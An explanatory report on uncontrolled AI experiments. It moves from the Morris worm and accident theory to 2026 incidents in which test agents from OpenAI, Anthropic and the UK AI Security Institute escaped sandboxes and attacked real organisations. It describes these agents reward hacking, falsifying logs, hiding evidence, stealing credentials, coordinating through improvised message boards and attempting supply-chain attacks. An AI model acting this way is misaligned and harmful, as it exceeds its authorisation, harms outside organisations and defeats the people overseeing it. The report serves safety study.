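# Uncontrolled AI experiments and the risk of irreversible disasters in finance, internet infrastructure and chemical design

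## What makes an AI experiment uncontrolled and its damage irreversible

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, operate computers and propose new molecules with little human help. Developers test these systems for dangerous abilities, and banks, internet companies and laboratories use them in their work. In both cases, a system can affect people who never agreed to take part, faster than anyone can stop it, and some of the damage may be permanent. The risks stand out in finance, internet infrastructure and chemical design because computers move money through banks and markets very quickly, much of the internet depends on a small number of shared components, and models that can design medicines can also design poisons.

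### The Morris worm

The problem is older than modern AI. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers and served mainly researchers. A worm is a program that runs on its own and copies itself from machine to machine. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal, Morris wanted to show how weak network security was. He meant the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice.

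The worm got in through flaws in two common utility programs, guessed passwords, and a setting that let trusted machines log in to each other without a password. A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An *exploit* is code that uses a vulnerability, and a *patch* is an update that fixes one.

Morris had built in a limit. The worm checked each machine for an existing copy and was supposed to leave the machine alone if it found one. But an administrator could have blocked the worm by making a clean machine falsely report a copy, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often each machine would face the check, and copies piled up until machines stopped working. The computer scientist Eugene Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, describes the mechanism a little differently, with one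 copy in seven becoming "immortal" and never looking for others, but in both accounts a small exception defeated the limit.

Morris also counted on restarts to limit the worm, since switching a computer off killed the worm on it and most machines were restarted every week or two. But Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* (1988) recounts that a restarted machine was overloaded again within minutes.

Nobody knows how many computers the worm reached. Press accounts put the number at 6,000. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), an audit for the US Congress, traced that figure to someone taking the estimated infection rate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 10 percent of machines, and applying it to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who queried users estimated the total at between 1,000 and 3,000.

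Stopping the worm took about two days. It was running by 5 or 6 p.m. on 2 November, and staff at Stanford found it at 9 p.m. A programmer at Berkeley sent out a first patch before 6 a.m. on 3 November. The patch closed only one of the ways in, so patched machines at Purdue University were infected again that afternoon. People at Berkeley and MIT had known of this gap for more than 12 hours and had not publicised it. Around 9 p.m. that day, Purdue staff confirmed a simple block that worked. By the evening of 4 November, most sites were free of the worm.

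Morris had tried to stop the worm. At 3.34 a.m. on the first night, a friend at Harvard anonymously posted instructions for killing it, but the clogged network delayed the message for well over 24 hours. Many sites had also disconnected to protect themselves, and GAO observed that this slowed the spread of fixes too.

An *uncontrolled experiment* is a test or deployment that affects outsiders and has no dependable boundary or means of stopping it. Morris's experiment was uncontrolled even though it had a limit, a brake and a recall message, because all three failed when he needed them.

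A badly run experiment can still fall outside the definition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how researchers at OpenAI accidentally flipped a sign while cleaning up code. Training then rewarded a language model for the opposite of what they wanted, and it produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight before anyone intervened. The researchers were slow to notice, but the model was still in training, so they could discard it.

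### Damage that nobody can undo

Whether a program's damage is permanent depends on what the program does once it arrives, not on how far it spreads. The worm did no known lasting harm. GAO found that it had destroyed no files and revealed no passwords. It did waste computing time and staff time, a loss the Harvard researcher estimated at $100,000 to $10 million. But computer experts told GAO that a slightly enhanced version could have erased files, or stayed hidden for weeks while altering them. That version might have spread just as fast and as far, with the same broken limit.

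Damage is *irreversible* when no amount of money or work can restore what people had before. Damage to data may or may not be reversible. An erased file can be restored from a clean backup. Slow, hidden alteration is harder to repair than erasure because the backups gradually fill with altered copies too.

A bank can often recover a mistaken payment while the money is still in the recipient's account. If the recipient has moved the money, or the payment system has no operator who can reverse the transfer, the sender has to find the recipient and hope they return it.

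Leaks of secrets and methods are harder to undo. A company cannot make a customer's medical history private again, although it can replace a stolen password in minutes. No patch can stop a recipe for a poison from working, whereas a method for breaking into a program loses most of its value once everyone has installed the patch. Leaks of a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, are also hard to undo because anyone with a copy can run the model.

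Deaths are irreversible, and they can happen without anyone intending harm. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk, where poor maintenance and a procedural failure let anthrax spores escape in April 1979, killing at least 66 people.

The size of the damage doesn't determine whether it is irreversible. A two-day outage at every research centre in a country can do far more damage than one leaked file and still be repairable. Repairable damage can also become permanent if it lasts. A hospital that loses its computers for an hour postpones some appointments, but if the outage lasts a week, patients may die.

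### The arithmetic of delay

Two intervals decide how long harm goes on. *Time to detection* (*D*) runs from the start of the harmful activity until someone responsible notices it. *Time to stop* (*S*) runs from then until the activity has ended. If harm accumulates at a constant rate *r*, the total is

*H* = *r* × (*D* + *S*)

Suppose a faulty program makes 30 wrong payments an hour. Staff notice after six hours and need two more to cut off its access, so it makes 240 wrong payments. Noticing the fault an hour sooner, or taking an hour less to cut off access, would prevent 30 of them.

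Self-copying programs follow a different rule. If one machine is affected at the start and the number doubles every *d* hours, then after *t* hours it is

*N* = 2^(*t*/*d*)

If the number of machines doubles every hour, one becomes 1,024 after 10 hours and 1,048,576 after 20. Stopping at hour 19 instead of hour 20 halves the total, whereas at a constant rate it would cut the total by only a twentieth.

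The 1988 figures imply that the number of infected machines doubled roughly every 57 to 72 minutes on average, assuming the worm spread from one machine to between 1,000 and 6,000 in the 12 hours to 5 a.m. At that rate, it had reached fewer than 20 machines when Stanford staff found it. The early spread was probably faster, since GAO says several sites reported the worm at 9 p.m., but even ten times as many machines would have been a small part of the final total. Most of the spread therefore came after detection, when people had no working way to stop it.

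The doubling formula describes only the early phase, before targets run out. The worm could run on only two families of computer, and it could not have infected a million machines because the network had only 60,000. Neither formula fits a disclosed secret, where the harm may be complete as soon as the first copy is made, in which case a quick response recovers nothing.

### Agents, evaluations and sandboxes

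Morris wrote out in advance everything his worm could do, but the operators of a present-day AI *agent* specify a goal and usually do not know beforehand what steps it will take. An agent is a model that has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes many steps on its own towards a goal.

Developers run *evaluations* on models, especially *frontier models* (the most capable general models of their time), to learn what they can do or tend to do. Evaluators often switch off some safeguards, because they learn little about whether a model could do a task if it refuses to try. Much of the protection then depends on the *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to isolate whatever runs inside it from other systems. But a sandbox is software, so it can contain vulnerabilities, including *zero-days*, which its maker does not yet know about.

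An evaluation of hacking skill runs a model capable of attacking computer systems, with its safeguards loosened, inside containment that may have unknown flaws. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives secure evaluation infrastructure its own heading, next to the assessment of loss-of-control risk.

### Accidents that no one designed

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of *normal accidents* after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and he looks back on it in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012). In a normal accident, everyone tries hard to play safe, but two or more small failures interact in a way nobody expected and cascade through the system. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) define the two properties that make this possible. *Interactive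 complexity* is the potential for unplanned interactions that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. *Tight coupling* means that each part has close links to many others, so a change in one quickly alters the rest.

The Three Mile Island accident had both. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators' instruments gave partly contradictory readings. A maintenance tag covered the lights showing that a different valve was shut.

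Perrow concluded that society should abandon such systems when an accident would be catastrophic and engineers cannot divide them into separate modules. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic. They agree that backup devices add complexity and can cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of metal that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant. But engineers can also simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers split the sky into sectors and kept enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake. The equivalent for an AI test is to remove connections, because a model on a machine with no route to the internet cannot attack anyone online.

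Perrow's theory covers fewer disasters than people might expect. He excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he blames on management failures; at Fukushima, the operator had received warnings and ignored them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that people in the organisations behind many famous disasters knew the hazards beforehand. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes one way people come to accept known hazards. They break a safety rule, nothing goes wrong, and after enough repetitions they treat the practice as normal. For example, Space Shuttle engineers saw damage to the booster seals on flight after flight before *Challenger* broke apart in 1986.

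Barkett and colleagues believe AI companies are drifting in the same way. Their historical cases make the mechanism plausible but, as they acknowledge, cannot show how often drift ends in disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) usefully requires anyone who applies Perrow's theory to an AI deployment to specify which parts interacted and how. This is easy for the Morris worm, which spread over the same network used to distribute the fix, so each overloaded machine delayed the repair of others. But the worm was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because Morris was breaking into other people's computers on purpose.

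### Accident, misuse and unsanctioned action

In an *accident*, nobody intends the harm. Either something breaks, or every part works as designed but the combination does damage. *Misuse* is a person's use of a system for a harmful purpose. An *unsanctioned action* is something a model does outside its instructions or against limits its operators set. For example, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in July 2026 the company's test models got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into another AI company's systems.

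The term "unsanctioned" describes behavior, whatever its cause. One common cause is *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Restricting who may use a model can reduce misuse, but it doesn't stop a model from leaving its sandbox during its own developer's test. Real cases mix the types, however. Weak permissions are an organisational failing that lets a malicious user or a straying model reach more systems. Morris's case was also mixed, since he intended the break-ins but not the crashes. He argued on appeal that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause the damage. The Second Circuit held that intent to gain access was enough and upheld his conviction. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

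### Four facts to establish

Cases as different as a trading error and a toxic molecule can be compared on four facts: which boundary failed, how long it took to detect the problem, how long it took to stop it, and what nobody could undo.

The time to notice a failure and the time to stop it are both hard to measure. The time to notice depends on whether one counts to the first symptom or to the discovery of the cause. At 7.30 a.m., Spafford noticed that his machines at Purdue were overloaded, took it for a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. He learned of the Morris worm 48 minutes later, when he read a colleague's warning. The time to stop depends on whether one counts to the first working block or to the clearing of most sites. A working block existed about 24 hours after Stanford staff found the worm, and clearing most sites took roughly another day.

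The last fact can be the hardest to establish. During the attack, many administrators feared that the worm was secretly altering files. Teams at MIT and Berkeley settled the matter by taking the program apart, which both had finished by 9 a.m. on 4 November. This worked because every copy carried the same fixed instructions. An AI agent chooses its steps as it goes, so investigators have to reconstruct what it did from logs, which is possible only if someone kept them and the agent could not change them.

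## OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI's security staff noticed something wrong eight days after the agents first reached Hugging Face's systems, and by then Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

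The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. All times in this section are in UTC.

### The test and its sandbox

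The evaluation, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 capture-the-flag hacking exercises. In each one, the agent must exploit one specified vulnerability to retrieve hidden information (the flag) from a target machine. As is common in such tests, OpenAI ran the evaluation without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products.

Two models took part in the break-in: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, and an internal research model of similar size. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work in groups, and never meant to release it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95 percent of the agents involved to the research model.

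The agents had no direct connection to the internet, and OpenAI meant them to work separately. But they could install software from a package server inside OpenAI's network, and that server could reach the internet. They all used the same server, so each could see files the others left there.

### Warnings in May and June

The trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It attacked the package server to get them and failed, but left a file behind. On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, deliberately left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, until the server had become a message board. On 26 May agents used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw that an agent was using the board and that agents were going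 online when they should not have been.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other machines. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

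The run went on for another week, until the agents' traffic knocked the server out late on 4 July. Investigators then found an administrator account that no employee had made. They took the server offline, rebuilt it, removed the login the agents had shared and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. The rebuild also wiped the message board, though the leaders handling the incident did not know of the board or understand its importance. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

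The decision of 27 June fits the drift towards accepting known hazards that Barkett and colleagues describe. The failure on 5 July was different because knowledge of the message board did not reach the people deciding whether it was safe to restart, although others at OpenAI had seen the board in May and again in June.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

At 00:06 on 8 July, agents exploited a weakness in the rebuilt server to reach the internet again, less than two days after the server came online. That afternoon they started a new message board. In the evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started another board, which became the main one. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

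The agents divided up the work. One agent with a large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on to other agents. Some agents with little budget left ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. But the agents also overwrote each other's files, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead.

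On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board. At 4.38 a.m. on 11 July agents obtained internal information from a Hugging Face production server, and at 4.07 p.m. they ran their first command on one. In under 13 hours they went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). About 700 agents took part in the attack.

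Around 1.30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process shut the agents down, since none had been discussing a shared deadline. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security alerts connected several signals and flagged the compromise. Hugging Face's staff then tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. OpenAI, which may have been one of those providers, had switched off such safeguards for its test agents. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an *open-weight model*, meaning one whose weights are public, and ran it on their own machines.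 It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model had carried it out. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the intruder had reached its data. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12.03 p.m. on 19 July over unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI's network. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its intruder, as Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

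### What the agents reached

The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and gained full control of at least one production machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for databases, cloud services, the company's internal network and its messaging platform. They also copied some private data, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account.

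In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used logins exposed online to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account as a relay and staging post and another for storage, and only read from the other two. They also took over a customer's test application on Modal, a cloud computing provider, and used it as a base for the attack. They did not breach Modal's own platform.

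Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets, and it checked that its published software was clean. Many developers build on what the company hosts, so altered software could have turned the break-in into a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches many victims through a supplier they all trust. The agents came close to this when they changed a private code repository and opened a draft request to merge the change. The request triggered an automated test run but was closed without a merge.

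Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a company can truthfully report that no unauthorised package shipped even if an intruder was able to alter one. Likewise, finding no bulk copying in the logs that investigators reviewed does not prove that no data was taken.

Most of the damage was repairable. Hugging Face replaced credentials, rebuilt machines and closed the way in. The copying of code and data is harder to reverse. The agents put some private data into public Hugging Face repositories, where other people could have copied it, and deleting the agents' copies would not delete any that other people had made.

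### Why the agents did it

OpenAI identifies four causes: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on goals from one another.

Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets cannot be exploited in the required way. An agent that gives up on an impossible task does no harm, but these agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them reason, the more likely they were to find the message board and join in.

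Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. One agent, for example, had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website did not let it set the time. It took full control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI later reviewed one training run and found that this sort of probing and the sharing of data through improvised channels both became more common as the run went on. The research model had trained during the weeks when the first message board and the route to the internet were open, so it may have carried the habit into the July tests.

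The agents could tell they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts very rarely changed what the agents did. One agent did judge the attack malicious and stay out. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but it consulted the other agents first, and the idea was dropped because of ethical objections.

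After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to do this could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software OpenAI uses in its products and their standing instructions, which tell the model to stay within bounds. If that result holds, an easy precaution was available. An evaluator can tell a model which machines are off limits even when its refusals are switched off.

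A hundredfold reduction would still leave some risk in a test of this size, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the number attacking Hugging Face had fallen in the same proportion, it would have gone from 700 to seven, and it took only one agent to find the logins that all the others used.

### Where the outside investigators differ

Wijk and colleagues agree with OpenAI that impossible tasks drove the agents to look for ways to cheat, but disagree about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's statement of 21 July described models fixated on finding solutions to the test. However, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the main board. They did not submit the flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second check on whether they had used the specified vulnerability. They went into Hugging Face mainly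 to learn how the scoring worked.

The investigators examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An automated classifier found that 97 showed interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Scoring was the main motive for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent, although these motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's August account also describes the agents' efforts to get past the scorer, so the two accounts now differ less.

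The agents attacked another company because they wrongly believed the test included this check. OpenAI's version of the test looked only at the flag, so they could have passed on the first day by submitting what they had.

The more serious disagreement is about whether the agents changed the records. Agents tried to falsify the logs of their own actions to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. But Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. All were small and obvious trials, and the investigators saw no sign that the agents wanted to deceive people. Still, some agents had learned to change part of the record that investigators rely on, and a more skilful falsification might have escaped notice.

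The investigation has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts to read, most of them extremely long, and delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making errors and describing the attackers' conduct too charitably. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argues that nobody should call such a report independent. Wijk and colleagues answer part of this objection in advance. They took no payment apart from computing credits, and they state that they noted anything important that OpenAI removed. They also published a finding about the logs that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. The objection is stronger on scope, because the terms of the investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the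 break-in and the company's response, and the public has to rely mainly on the two companies' own statements about those.

### How long it took to notice and to stop

Detection took 11 days and 12 hours, measured from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July to OpenAI's alert on 19 July, or 8 days and 7 hours measured from when they first took information from Hugging Face. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's estimate that the agents were inside its systems for only roughly two and a half days. The attack had therefore ended before the alert, and nothing OpenAI did afterwards could have shortened it.

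These figures are measured from the start of the July activity. If the harmful activity began when agents first reached the internet on 26 May, staff noticed it almost at once, but stopping it took nearly eight weeks. In that case, OpenAI's main problem was that people who saw the behaviour did not treat it as a reason to stop.

Once OpenAI did decide to act, the shutdown went in stages.

| Step | Time since the alert of 19 July |
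|---|---|
| Responders begin stopping the active ExploitGym runs, 19 July, 5.37 p.m. | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI blocks the evaluation from running at all, 20 July | Within 36 hours |
| Staff report all work with the research model's family shut down and lock its weights, 23 July | About 4 days |
| OpenAI halts all training and use of the research model and models derived from it, 25 July | About 6 days |
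| Staff find and shut down one more little-used version from the same family, 29 July | About 10 days |

The last step shows that the 23 July report was premature. Although OpenAI owned the machines and the weights, it needed ten days to find every running version.

In the first five and a half hours, while responders investigated, agents inside OpenAI's network read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. They also took control of the machine running the package server and created a new administrator account, which staff deleted early the next morning. Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made and disabled 311 sections of the server that agents had used for messages.

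Some of the agents active that day ran on a different internal model. They had found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to make themselves administrators again. Switching off the first model would not have prevented agents running on other models from doing this.

OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity, which reverses the default of 27 June. OpenAI believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company improved the monitor by studying this incident.

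### Loss of control or an insecure sandbox

People disagree about what the incident proves. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in a personal capacity that it might be the last such warning (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Planned Obsolescence). In this view, the incident matters because the agents chose to attack a company nobody had told them to target, organised themselves to do it, and continued after recognising that it was out of bounds.

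Sceptics see an ordinary security failure. The sandbox contained a shared server with a route to the internet, agents had been getting out through that server since May, and OpenAI restarted the tests without removing it. Dubach finds explanations that look only at the model weak, because security, tools and permissions all affect what an agent can do. Another reason for caution is that a company that sells hacking-capable models may gain from a story about how capable they are. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins said OpenAI's announcement was primarily public relations and secondarily an admission of fault.

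The sceptics are right about how the agents got out. OpenAI effectively admitted this when it removed the package server from that environment and at first denied all outbound connections. A sandbox with no such server would have prevented this attack, whatever the agents were trying to do. The incident also fits poorly with Perrow's idea of a normal accident, because OpenAI's staff had seen most of the parts involved in action before July. Several parts did interact in a way nobody planned, and OpenAI describes the combination of events as rare and unexpected.

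However, weak sandbox security does not explain why the agents looked for a way out, or why they kept going once they were out. They also exploited more than one weakness, getting through a server that OpenAI had just repaired and then through the defences of a second company. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too, so OpenAI's mistakes alone do not explain the behaviour.

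Whether the incident counts as loss of control depends on how the term is defined. For eleven days the agents did things that no one at OpenAI had asked for, and no one there knew the full extent of what they were doing. But there is no sign that they resisted being switched off. The runs ended when staff ended them, even though agents by then had administrator rights over part of the network. The incident is strong evidence that agents can escape supervision for days, but it provides no evidence that they can prevent people from stopping them once they are noticed.

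### Hospitals, banks and power grids

Hugging Face was a working company with a security team and AI-assisted monitoring, so the attack is evidence of what these agents can do outside a laboratory. Hospitals and banks also run cloud servers, depend on shared software and have employees who leave passwords where others can find them. Agents this capable could probably break into some of their office systems.

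Breaking into a system is only the first step towards a disaster. The agents never had to move money past a bank's checks or operate grid equipment that engineers can also control by hand. Hugging Face was also exposed in a particular way, because it automatically processes files that strangers upload. The agents were looking for information and had no reason to destroy anything, and at least one refrained when it could have. An attacker who wanted to do damage might use the same skills differently, but this case doesn't show how far such an attacker would get.

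The outage of 4 July may be the more relevant event for a hospital. The agents unintentionally crashed OpenAI's package server by using it too heavily, and it stayed down until staff rebuilt it more than a day later. OpenAI lost some research time, but a similar outage at a hospital might block access to patient records.

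## Test attacks that reached real organisations: Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July 2026 led Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, to search its test records for similar behaviour. The search began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three cases of Claude breaking into the systems of real organisations. On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, caught agents attacking third parties during an evaluation. In these cases a route to the internet was already open, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken through a barrier to get online.

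### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six hit the same company, so Anthropic counts three incidents. This rate is a poor guide to how Claude behaves once a real target is within reach, because in most runs it probably had no reason to look beyond the target it was given.

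All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that supplies such evaluations. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. It did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. The prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag. As in OpenAI's test, the hacking filters were off.

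Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success, then found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. In July Anthropic reported that Claude had taken credentials and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, adds that Claude downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user's account. It may be possible to repair the deletion, but not to undo the disclosure of the messages.

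Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It read a document with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name. To register, it needed an email address, and to get one it needed a phone number. It looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to buy a phone number before it found a free email service that PyPI accepted.

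The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which check new packages for malware by installing them on isolated machines. One of those machines leaked login credentials, and Claude used them to enter the company's live database. Claude was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

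Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided the internet must be fake, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that issued the websites' security certificates and partly because the machines' clocks showed 2026. The certificates and the date were genuine.

The third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model searched for the target online, tested at length whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's system, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. Later it noticed the name of a real company, judged the company out of scope and stopped. In July Anthropic presented this as a cautiously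 hopeful sign because the model was its latest. But when researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of attempts.

### A fourth incident

Anthropic had used AI agents for its first search, and they missed a set of transcripts. In August, while collecting records for an outside review by METR, staff found a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but the quit command did not work. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run. It also found a way onto the internet, gained administrator access to an outsider's machine, changed the settings and read one person's private information.

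A working way to quit the task might have prevented this. In a later experiment, Anthropic replayed the episode from the moment the research model lost its target, but told the model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty. The model quit within four turns every time. Anthropic has since scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

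AISI had deliberately allowed the agents internet access because they needed to download tools and because it wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had judged the risk of allowing access acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough.

The evaluation consisted of 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 percent), compared with one of 35 Sol runs (3 percent).

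Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It proposed a malicious change to an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. It also sent real people files and messages designed to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run hidden code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

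The maintainer refused the change, so the supply-chain attack failed. A member of the public was suspicious of one piece of code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

In its four incidents, Anthropic saw no attempt by Claude to hide evidence or work with other agents, but in AISI's test Mythos 5 hid evidence of its actions. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts, much as OpenAI's agents had used their message boards. Some prompts wrongly led agents to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. This does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also targeted outsiders in some runs where they had what they needed to solve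 the task legitimately.

### Meta and Irregular

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists a case at Meta alongside those at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself. It cites a Reuters article of 5 August, which relays a report by *The Information* that Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing. This indirect evidence suggests that a third developer had the same problem, but it cannot establish which boundary failed, how long anyone took to notice or what the other company lost.

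Anthropic's published account gives only one side of a mistake it shared with Irregular. Anthropic says that neither firm knew the machines were online, and that both could have checked the connections and read the logs more carefully. It also says Irregular is conducting its own investigation. Anthropic is making the repairs as though it alone were responsible, which is a reasonable way to fix a system but leaves open which firm was supposed to close the connection.

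### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Case | Time to detection | How the tester found out |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | About seven months | Staff were collecting transcripts for METR |
| Earliest of Anthropic's other incidents, April | About three months | OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | 11 days 12 hours | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials |
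| AISI's test, July | Up to three days | A monitoring tool flagged unusual traffic |

AISI was the only tester to catch its agents while they were still attacking outsiders. Its security staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and ended every run within an hour. The detection was partly lucky, because the agent had turned to Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub and the institute had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself. AISI has since searched around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

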